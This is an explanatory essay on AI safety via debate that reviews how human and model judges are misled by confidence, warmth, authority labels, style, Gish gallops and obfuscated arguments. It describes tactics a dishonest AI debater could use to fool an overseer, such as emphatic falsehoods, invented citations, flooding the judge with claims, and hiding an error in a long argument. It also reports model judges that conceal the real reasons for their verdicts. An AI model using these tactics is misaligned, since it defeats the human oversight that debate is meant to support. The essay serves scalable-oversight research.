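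Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision. Three bear directly on a debate judge: biased judgment, limited attention, and the difficulty of verifying claims without expertise. They don't all have the same remedy. Higher pay or an extra round might have helped the judges who missed clear arguments, but would do little for someone who lacks the mathematics to follow a step in a proof. Selecting and training judges could help with known biases, though a debater trained against the improved judges would look for whatever errors remained.

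Inattention may become a bigger problem as AI systems improve. UK AISI points out that people who audit AI systems may see long runs of acceptable work, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure. If debate training made honesty the usual strategy, judges would face the same difficulty, because most of the objections they heard would be to correct answers.

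## Confidence, fluency and authority as misleading cues

A judge who can't follow an argument can still notice whether the debater sounds certain, writes fluently, cites studies or claims expertise, because noticing these takes no knowledge of the subject. Relying on such cues can be reasonable. For example, someone who can't assess a diagnosis is probably right to prefer a doctor who seems sure of it to one who seems to be guessing.

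Confidence is informative only if it varies with accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure 80% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. When it sounds sure, the odds that it is right are 0.7 × 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.2, which is a chance of about 90%. If it instead sounds sure 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the chance stays at 70%.

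Researchers used to advise courts and police to disregard an eyewitness's confidence, but according to the Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white?*, they now generally agree that it is a sign of accuracy. It can become misleading, however. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigator might show a witness a lineup containing only suspects and, after a hesitant choice, tell the witness that it was clearly right. The witness would then express more confidence the next time, and the jury would see an honest witness who was certain and wrong. Training debaters to win verdicts could have a similar effect, because if judges favour debaters who sound certain, both sides will learn to sound that way.

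### How people treat confident advisers

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This is called the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the adviser's confidence roughly matched how often the estimates were right. The students tended to prefer the other adviser, who was overconfident.

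Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what happens when people can find out whether an adviser is right. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Each received advice from a fictional adviser who was always right or always wrong, and who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some could give up one lottery ticket to find out, and others never found out. The table shows how far, on average, people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting the adviser's estimate completely.

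| Feedback on the advice | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

Without feedback, people followed right and wrong advice about equally, moving 77% of the way toward right advice and 79% of the way toward wrong advice. With free feedback, they moved 82% of the way toward right advice and 53% of the way toward wrong advice, and the remaining effect of confidence could be due to chance.

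When feedback was free, participants also rated wrong advisers as less credible if they had been confident, giving them an average of 2.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.98 for those who had not been confident. But confidence did not significantly reduce wrong advisers' influence on people's estimates in either of the two studies. Finding out about errors seems to have removed the advantage of confidence without reversing it.

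When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to buy the feedback that would have shown that confidence to be unjustified.

### Whether an opponent can supply the correction

Two studies of witnesses resemble debate more closely, because people had to compare two accounts. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes one version with two witnesses to a car accident. People believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the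 unconfident one more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had people choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other, and again found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified.

An opponent in a debate could expose errors in the same way without being asked, so the judge wouldn't have to decide whether checking was worth a lottery ticket. However, participants in the psychology experiments learned about the errors from researchers they had no reason to doubt, while a debate judge learns about them from a rival who benefits from alleging an error whether or not there is one. The allegation should reduce a debater's credibility only if the judge can confirm it, for instance by checking a quotation or repeating a short calculation. If the judge can't, the exchange is closer to the condition without feedback, in which confidence had the most influence.

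The dishonest side can also use this kind of correction. The witnesses' mistake was unrelated to the accident, yet it changed whom people believed about it. A dishonest debater could look for a harmless slip in a confident and otherwise correct case, then urge the judge to distrust the rest. The honest side can protect itself by expressing doubt where it has any, but this will make it somewhat less persuasive if nobody exposes the other side's errors.

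Some displays of confidence are also hard to refute. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who expressed confidence in words with those who expressed it through manner, such as tone of voice and posture. Once participants learned how badly the overconfident people had performed, they thought less of those who had put their confidence into words than of cautious people. But they still preferred those who had shown confidence only through manner to cautious people, unless the manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since speaking loudly doesn't commit the speaker to a specific level of certainty, such as 95%.

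In written debates, a polished style and technical vocabulary may influence judges much as voice and posture do in spoken ones. An opponent can refute "I am certain that the story says this" by finding the passage, but can't refute an expert-sounding style that way. Debate rules could address this by requiring debaters to state a probability for each specific claim, which would give the opponent an explicit statement to challenge.

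If the same model argues both sides, a bad reputation from earlier debates would also be of little use to the judge. The judge might learn that the model is often overconfident, but not which copy to believe.

### Friendly chatbots and human judges

Warmth is even less related to accuracy than confidence is, but it still affects what people believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who saw the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar suggest that the conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that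 lacks judgment.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no such option. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone did not help. Where checking was optional, part of this difference may be because people who were already sceptical had more reason to click.

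Because all the health information was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would also have increased belief in true information. If the style raised both equally, it would make people more trusting without giving falsehood an advantage. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave right answers to three and wrong answers to three. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one.

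Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Those who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which gives every judge a second AI system's view, including those who would never have looked for one. But participants chose their own sources, so the people who consulted a second system may simply have been better at the task. Participants' pay also didn't depend on being right.

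Manner may matter less in actual debates. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, superficial behaviour led to far fewer wrong verdicts than missed arguments did, but those judges could see quotations from the story. A judge with nothing to check would probably rely more on manner.

### Emphatic falsehoods before a model judge

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested whether a model judge would prefer a forceful falsehood to a plainly stated truth. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally. Another was told to express no doubt and defended a wrong answer as forcefully and emotionally as it could. A third copy read both and chose between them, and neither side could reply to the other. The five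 models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge was misled and also how confident it was at the time. They combined the judge's own rating with the probability it assigned to its verdict. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92, for example, give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Their main measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, is

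(total confidence in wrong verdicts) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

Suppose a judge is wrong in three debates out of ten. If its confidence averages 0.4 when it is wrong and 0.8 when it is right, the measure is 1.2/6.8, or about 18%. If the averages are swapped, it is 2.4/5.2, or about 46%. The measure is higher than the plain error rate of 30% only when the judge is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts. It is therefore useful when compared with the error rate, but not on its own, because a judge that is often wrong can have the same figure as one that is seldom wrong but very confident in its mistakes.

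All five models sometimes chose the emphatic falsehood, often with high confidence. Their self-rated confidence was usually lower when they were wrong, although Phi-4, one of the two largest, stayed fairly confident in its mistakes. Most models also did worse on the TruthfulQA questions that were not written to be tricky.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to tone. The true answer was always neutral and the false one always emphatic, so the judge may have responded to the emotion, to the lack of doubt, or to a misconception it already shared. Separating these would take two more conditions, an emphatic true answer and a neutral false one. In a real debate, the honest side could also argue forcefully.

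Length was the only cue that Agarwal and Khanna varied on its own, from 30 to 300 words. Most judges did best at 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers left out too much and longer ones gave emotional language more room. Because both sides had the same limit, the finding can inform how long debates should be but doesn't show whether a judge prefers the longer of two answers.

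### Labels, citations and elaborate writing

Labels allow a cleaner test, because researchers can swap them without changing the answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) did this with GPT-4o as the judge on ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations. GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source than when the labels were reversed. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. Judges also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950.

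The judges never mentioned the labels in their written explanations, and justified their verdicts by qualities such as clarity and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges rarely acknowledged such cues. A model judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether authority influenced it, and repeating the debate with the labels swapped is a much better test. Developers can remove labels, but they can't as easily stop a debater from appealing to experts.

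The evidence on citations is harder to apply to debate. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more (produce more false content), and the prestige of the cited journal or conference had little effect. The largest increases, of 3 to 22 percentage points, came from fabricated citations attached to true claims. The study varied whether the claim was true separately from whether the citation was real, but it measured how models respond to cited claims, not which of two debaters they would believe.

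By contrast, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests authority bias by having a model add invented studies to wrong answers and rewrite right answers in a casual, hesitant way. This makes the case hard for judges, but a wrong verdict could be due to the fake studies, the hesitant wording, or both.

The best evidence on writing style comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles, from plain to elaborate, with the same content in each. JEV is a cheap judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no reasoning. The paper compares it with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, and Skywork, a model trained to score answers.

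| Judge | Both answers in the same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| JEV | 85.4% | 76.6% |

Skywork was right on only 70.6% of the pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. JEV's preference for elaborate writing also helped it when the right answer was more elaborate. On everyday chat questions, it beat GPT-6 by 10 points in those cases and lost by 9 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

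JEV's deficit on the misleading pairs was largest in code and mathematics, at 22 and 23 points, where a judge has to work out whether an answer is correct. It was close to zero on requests that a model should refuse. This fits the idea that judges rely on style when they can't check content, although JEV was also worse than GPT-6 at code and mathematics generally. GPT-6 probably resisted the misleading style because it could solve most of the problems itself. That resistance may not carry over to overseeing a stronger system, where the judge often can't solve the problems.

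The elaborate answers in RM-Bench were also longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of style from that of length. Li and colleagues tested for a length preference on a different set of hard questions. Where the two answers differed in length, JEV chose the longer one 46% of the time and the longer one was right 50% of the time, so JEV evidently didn't favour longer answers just because they were longer.

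### When both debaters expect to win

Debaters' confidence may be a poor guide for a judge, because language models can grow more confident even after hearing their opponents' arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) examined 60 debates between ten language models on policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately recorded its estimated chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged about 146% at the start and 167% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

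Differences in ability can't explain this, because it also happened when models debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, and it rose by about as much when each side could see the other's confidence. Even when models were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Asking each model to consider how its opponent could win was the most effective remedy, reducing the rise to about 3 percentage points.

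To see what a judge could learn from such figures, let a be the chance that the honest side sounds sure and b the chance that the dishonest side does, and suppose that the two are independent and the judge starts out undecided. If only one debater sounds sure, the odds that it is the honest one are

a(1 − b) to b(1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, these odds are 16 to 1, so a confident debater facing a hesitant one would almost certainly be right. With a = b = 0.8, the odds are even. If both debaters sound sure, the judge learns nothing from their confidence, whatever the values of a and b, because this is equally likely whichever debater is right. The judge would have been in this position in most of Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

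The debaters' exact confidence figures might still help a little. If one side gives itself 90% and the other 80%, scaling the figures to add up to 100% gives the first side about 53%. But the ten models' average opening figures ranged from 65% to 79%, so a 10-point gap may only reflect how confident each model usually is. Confidence also rose on average in every version of the experiment, so a rise during the debate isn't evidence that a debater has answered its opponent.

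A fall in confidence might be more informative because it is unusual. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't test this, since their questions had no known answers and their AI judges often disagreed about who had won. Conversations run by Jones and colleagues offer some support, because models conceded almost only when they were defending a false answer. A judge should take such concessions seriously, but training that rewards only winning would soon eliminate them.

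A more basic problem is that a debater's estimate of its chance of winning measures how persuasive it expects to be. A dishonest debater who knows that the judge is easy to fool could give itself a 90% chance of winning and be perfectly calibrated. To learn about the truth, the judge would have to ask how likely the answer is to be correct, but a debater assigned to the false side has no reason to reply honestly.

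Ordinary hedging in a model's prose is no more reliable. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models did not use expressions such as "probably" and "I am certain" consistently enough to indicate how accurate an answer was. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same expression could accompany very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. Expressed confidence also varies by language. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 96% of GPT-4o's answers in English contained moderate or strong expressions of confidence, whereas in Japanese most of its expressions were hedges. The confidence a judge saw in the English answers would therefore reflect a convention of English as much as the model's knowledge.

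### The judge's own confidence

The judge's confidence in its verdict is a different signal, and in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, it did track accuracy among human judges. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, and the rest only about 56% of the time. Judges were that confident in about 34% of their correct verdicts and 18% of their wrong ones. They were still overconfident, since verdicts given with at least 85% confidence should be right at least 85% of the time.

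One likely reason is that the judges, unlike debaters, had nothing to gain by sounding sure. Hearing both cases may also have helped, since confidence was a poor guide in the quiz by Jones and colleagues, where people rated theirs before hearing any argument.

Confidence was also useful in JEV, the model judge studied by Li and colleagues. Across three sets of questions, JEV was right in 94.7% of the cases where its confidence was at least 90%, and in 67.7% of the others. If a stronger judge exists, a developer could accept JEV's confident verdicts and send the other cases to the stronger judge, as Li and colleagues did.

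But the cues that mislead a judge can also make it more confident. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% where the right answer was more elaborate. Judges did worst when they had to check general-purpose answers for false statements without any source material. JEV and two GPT models were right 54% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while their average confidence was above 90%. A developer who plans to rely on confident verdicts should therefore measure their accuracy on debates where the false side is better presented, because training would tend to produce such debates.

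## Many weak claims and the cost of refuting them

A debater can also win by making more claims than its opponent has room to answer. Each claim may be weak, and the opponent may know what is wrong with all of them, but a false claim usually takes fewer words to make than to correct. Refutation cost is the words, time or judge attention needed to answer a false claim, compared with what is needed to make it. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this Brandolini's law, although the factor of ten is a figure of speech.

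Debaters call the deliberate use of this imbalance a Gish gallop. Eugenie Scott, executive director of the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in the United States, coined the term in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994). She named it after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. In the usual format, the creationist could speak for 45 minutes or more without interruption. One of Scott's examples is the claim that evolution did not happen because the biologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record doesn't support gradual change. The claim takes one sentence, but the reply has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution goes, not whether it occurs, and that a famous scientist's word wouldn't settle the question anyway.

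According to Scott, a biologist who answered a handful of such claims would still lose, because the audience would think "Yeah, but" about the rest. In a later definition quoted by NCSE, Scott includes information that is "accurate or not", as long as the opponent can't refute it in the time available.

Scott was writing from experience, and her account can't show how much the gallop itself achieved. She also says creationist groups filled the halls with their own supporters, some of whom came by church bus.

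### The cost that AI does not remove

To answer a false claim, somebody has to find the error, put it into words, and get the judge to take in the correction. An AI debater can do the first two with much less effort than a biologist on a stage. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite human debaters took about 95 seconds to send a reply of 54 words, while AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Some errors are hard to find even for a strong model, but the claims in a Gish gallop are usually shallow.

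The judge's attention is still limited. In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded participants who read the debate faster than 400 words a minute. Even at that speed, a judge would need 44 seconds to read one 294-word reply.

Debate formats therefore limit length. For example, Carro and colleagues gave their AI debaters three rounds and a word limit. But an equal limit doesn't change the refutation cost. Suppose a false claim takes c words to make and r words to refute, and each side has W words. The false side can make W/c claims and the honest side can refute W/r of them, so the share refuted is

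(W/r) / (W/c) = c/r.

The share of claims the honest side can answer doesn't depend on the word limit W. If claims take 15 words and rebuttals take 50, that share is 30%, whether each side has 150 words or 15,000.

Scott proposed narrowing the subject instead. One side would speak for ten minutes on a single agreed topic, the other would have five minutes to reply, and the first would have two minutes to respond. They would then swap roles for the next topic. This limits how many different claims a speaker can make before the other side answers.

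### One debate under three judging rules

With 150 words each, the false side makes ten 15-word claims and the honest side refutes three of them. Who wins depends on how the judge treats the seven unanswered claims.

Suppose first that the judge counts each side's unrefuted claims. The honest side can also make 15-word claims, but each rebuttal uses about as many words as three of them.

| Claims the honest side refutes | Claims it makes itself | False claims left standing |
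|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |

If the judge simply counts unrefuted claims, the honest side does best by skipping rebuttals and making as many claims as it can, which gives it a tie. A rebuttal is worthwhile only if it takes fewer words than a new claim. A real judge would weigh claims instead of counting them, and one strong argument might outweigh ten weak ones. But the judge would first have to recognize that the ten are weak, and the rebuttals were meant to show that.

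Competitive debate uses a stricter rule, under which a debater who doesn't answer an argument concedes it. Some AI experiments have adopted a version of this, including Prasad and Nguyen's, in which AI judges tracked "dropped arguments". Under this rule, the judge in the example would accept the seven unanswered false claims as true, however weak they were. If any of the seven was enough to establish the false answer, the honest side would lose. To be safe, it would have to answer all ten, which would take 500 words.

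Treating silence as a concession makes sense in the cat-and-dog game, where one pixel is enough to disprove a false claim. When a debater has room to answer only three of ten claims, the judge cannot infer from silence whether the other seven are true. A judge should therefore treat silence as a concession only when the debater had room to reply.

The third rule comes from Irving and colleagues, who propose that exposing a flaw in one of an opponent's arguments should be enough to win, however many others the opponent has made. Under this rule, the honest side can pick whichever of the ten claims is easiest to refute, refute it in 50 words, and win with 100 words to spare.

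Under this rule, a gallop makes a liar easier to catch. Suppose each false claim has a 30% chance, independent of the others, of having a refutation the judge will accept. A liar who makes one claim gets caught 30% of the time. With ten claims, the chance that at least one is refutable is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the honest side can't tell in advance which refutation will work and has room to try only three, it still succeeds about 66% of the time. A sensible liar would therefore make one claim that is very hard to refute, perhaps a long argument with a hidden error.

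### When the single-flaw rule fails

The rule is easiest to justify when every part of a case is necessary, as in the prime-counting game. The claims in a gallop are separate reasons for the same answer, so refuting one of ten leaves the other nine unrefuted. The rule then penalises misleading the judge, but the verdict may not show which answer is right. Irving and colleagues would have judges punish misleading behaviour even if the debate then left the original question unanswered. That makes sense in training, where the verdict is meant to shape the debaters, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to learn the answer from the debate.

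Judges may also refuse to apply the rule, which Irving and colleagues expect some to find unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. This resembles Scott's "Yeah, but". Irving and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit instructions.

The example shows roughly how reliable the judge would have to be. If the honest side refutes one claim and makes six of its own, it wins when the judge applies the single-flaw rule and loses nine to six when the judge counts claims. If it makes ten claims and refutes none, it ties either way, which gives it an even chance of winning if a coin flip settles ties. Refuting is then the better strategy only if the judge applies the rule in more than half of debates. If the judge applies it less often, training would teach the honest side to make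 many claims instead of refuting.

Honest speakers also make mistakes. If each claim in an honest case has a 5% chance of containing a small error, a case with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one. Each side might then expose a flaw in the other's case, and the rule wouldn't determine the winner. An honest debater can reduce this risk by making fewer claims. With two claims, the chance falls to about 10%. A judge could also ignore trivial errors, but would then have to decide which errors were trivial, and the dishonest side would argue that all of its errors were.

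A debater cannot always say less, because some true answers rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that in these cases debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### Whether volume persuades people

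The best evidence that making more claims persuades people comes from experiments without an opponent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

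The models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling a large Llama model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. Many true claims should therefore persuade about as well as many false ones, so making more claims doesn't by itself favour either side of a debate.

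These figures also show that most debaters who argued as these models did would lose under a strict single-flaw rule, even when they were defending the right answer. The models made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate, which is about 0.9 errors. In the conditions designed to be most persuasive, they made 22.1 claims and 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 errors.

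Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested volume directly by making some AI persuaders write messages of human length at human speed, which reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Persuasion fell by 4.2 percentage points, and the AI was then no more persuasive than coached elite debaters. The restriction also changed message length and speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Listeners were hardly any more likely to think that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate.

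Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a larger number might make it more likely that one suits the listener, or people might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. In a debate, if each claim adds a little, refuting three out of ten should remove about 30% of the effect. If a single claim did the persuading, refuting three others would achieve almost nothing, and the honest side would have to guess which one mattered to the judge. If the judge is impressed by the number, simply pointing out the tactic might help.

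Liu and colleagues came closer to testing how the number of arguments affects a debate. In one version of their detective debates, they gave one side an additional supporting reason, and verdicts moved towards that side by 11.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the shift could be due to chance. One extra reason is also far fewer than a Gish gallop would involve, and the debaters were not allowed to invent facts.

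Across all four kinds of manipulation in that experiment, only 30% of participants could say which side was using one. Those participants chose the manipulating side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a tactic may protect a judge, but participants were asked to identify the side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

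### When weak claims weaken a case

Psychologists also describe a dilution effect, in which weak or irrelevant information makes strong evidence less convincing. One explanation is that people average the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose a debater has one argument of strength 8 and adds four of strength 2. The total rises from 8 to 16, but the average falls from 8 to 3.2. A judge who averages would therefore find the debater more convincing with the first argument alone.

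This doesn't necessarily conflict with the persuasion experiments. A weak claim can lower the average only if the listener recognises that it is weak, and listeners in those experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An opponent might help the judge recognise weak claims. By refuting three of ten claims, the honest side could lower the judge's opinion of the whole case, including the seven claims it had no room to answer. A judge who averaged would then be applying a mild form of the single-flaw rule without being told to. This is only a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both the number of claims and the presence of a rebuttal.

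### Claim volume and model judges

Model judges differ in how they respond to extra arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had AI advocates argue opposite sides of 15 appeal cases on which the original judges had disagreed. They tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The side with more arguments won more often before 15 of the 20, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight judges, and not always in the same direction:

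| Judge | Win rate of the side with more arguments |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 models (four judges) | 55% to 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (two judges) | 43% to 45% |

The results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are consistent with a dilution effect, but they have other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more arguments than the other advocates, so a judge biased against its style would also appear biased against larger numbers of arguments. The advocates averaged only about 3.5 to 4.3 arguments each, far fewer than in a Gish gallop. Counting arguments is also subjective, and two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions. Because the cases had no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis couldn't test whether additional arguments led judges into error.

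Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tested persuasion toward known falsehoods, but with no opponent arguing against them. In one example, a long list of superficial arguments convinced GPT-4o that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists was Thai, after appeals to authority had failed. In another, about where the writer Eugen Roth had worked, appeals to authority succeeded and a long list failed. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the effect of using many arguments depends on the claim.

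A galloping debater may be able to repeat one claim instead of making ten different ones. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct evidence for the other side. It also cites a study of 13 open-weight models in which repetition could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider the credibility of sources weakened their bias towards repeated claims but did not fully restore their original ranking of the sources. Stronger judges may be harder to sway with bulk, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that harmless padding influenced them much less than it did a very small model.

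Repetition should take far fewer words to answer than a gallop of distinct claims. In the example with 50-word rebuttals, the honest side could answer ten versions of one claim in 50 words instead of 500, but only if the judge recognised that all ten were the same.

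## Long arguments whose error cannot be located

An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither the honest side nor the judge can locate, even if the honest side is certain that the conclusion is false. It is harder to answer than a Gish gallop, in which the honest side knows what is wrong with each claim and lacks only the room to say so. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct obfuscated arguments, and said they had found no rule to prevent this.

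### The physics debates

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators had people debate physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but answered at least one easy physics question wrong, which suggested they couldn't solve the debated problems alone.

Dishonest debaters kept steering the discussion toward confusing topics and away from the weak parts of their case. They avoided precise answers and used ambiguous words, choosing a meaning later, when they knew which one suited them. Barnes and Christiano dealt with the ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. To stop the evasion, they gave the debate a fixed structure. Each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's,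 and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This is recursive debate, and the prime-counting game is a simple case of it. The judge follows a single path through a tree of claims that may be enormous. The path leads to the error only if the honest side knows which branch to choose. Bob can count the primes in each half, but the honest side in the physics debates often did not know which branch contained the mistake.

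### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. All the steps sound plausible, the conclusion depends on every one, and exactly one is wrong. Each step is a substantial claim that Bob can't settle by himself. He reached the right answer by a different route, so he knows only that Alice has made an error somewhere. He may challenge one step, and the judge rules correctly on any step it is shown.

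Bob can do no better than choose a step at random, so he picks the flawed one 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge correctly finds that the challenged step is sound, and Alice wins. If each step rests on 100 smaller ones, and only one of those smaller steps contains an error, Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 10,000.

Only one of the five claims in the premise behind debate fails here, the claim that Bob can find the flaw. The flaw exists, he could point to it by giving a number from 1 to 100, and the judge would recognise it. A better judge doesn't help Bob find it.

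An honest Alice with a sound argument of the same length would win every debate, which gives her an advantage of one percentage point over a dishonest Alice. Training could in theory use even this small difference, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate that in practice it would take about 100 debates to expose the error once, or about 10,000 in the nested version.

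The judge could instead accept a vaguer objection, such as "one of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell which". But then a dishonest Bob could defeat any sound argument by saying the same thing. The two situations look almost identical to the judge, because in both the argument is complicated, one debater says it probably contains no error, the other says it probably does, and whichever step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

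The remedies for a gallop, more room and the single-flaw rule, don't help here either, because the debater can't find a flaw to expose. The judge also shouldn't treat Bob's silence as a concession, because Bob would be silent about the error whether or not the conclusion was true.

### How to hide an error from yourself

Alice doesn't need to know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. Let F be a false conclusion and P a statement that has an even chance of being true. Alice makes two claims:

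- P is true.
- If P is true, then F is true.

The two claims together imply F, so at least one must be false. If P is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If P is true, only the second is false. Nobody can tell which claim is wrong without knowing whether P is true. Alice can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After seven rounds she has 2⁷ = 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a less than 1% chance of being the false one.

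A more familiar version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody is known to have found. Alice says that it is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number.

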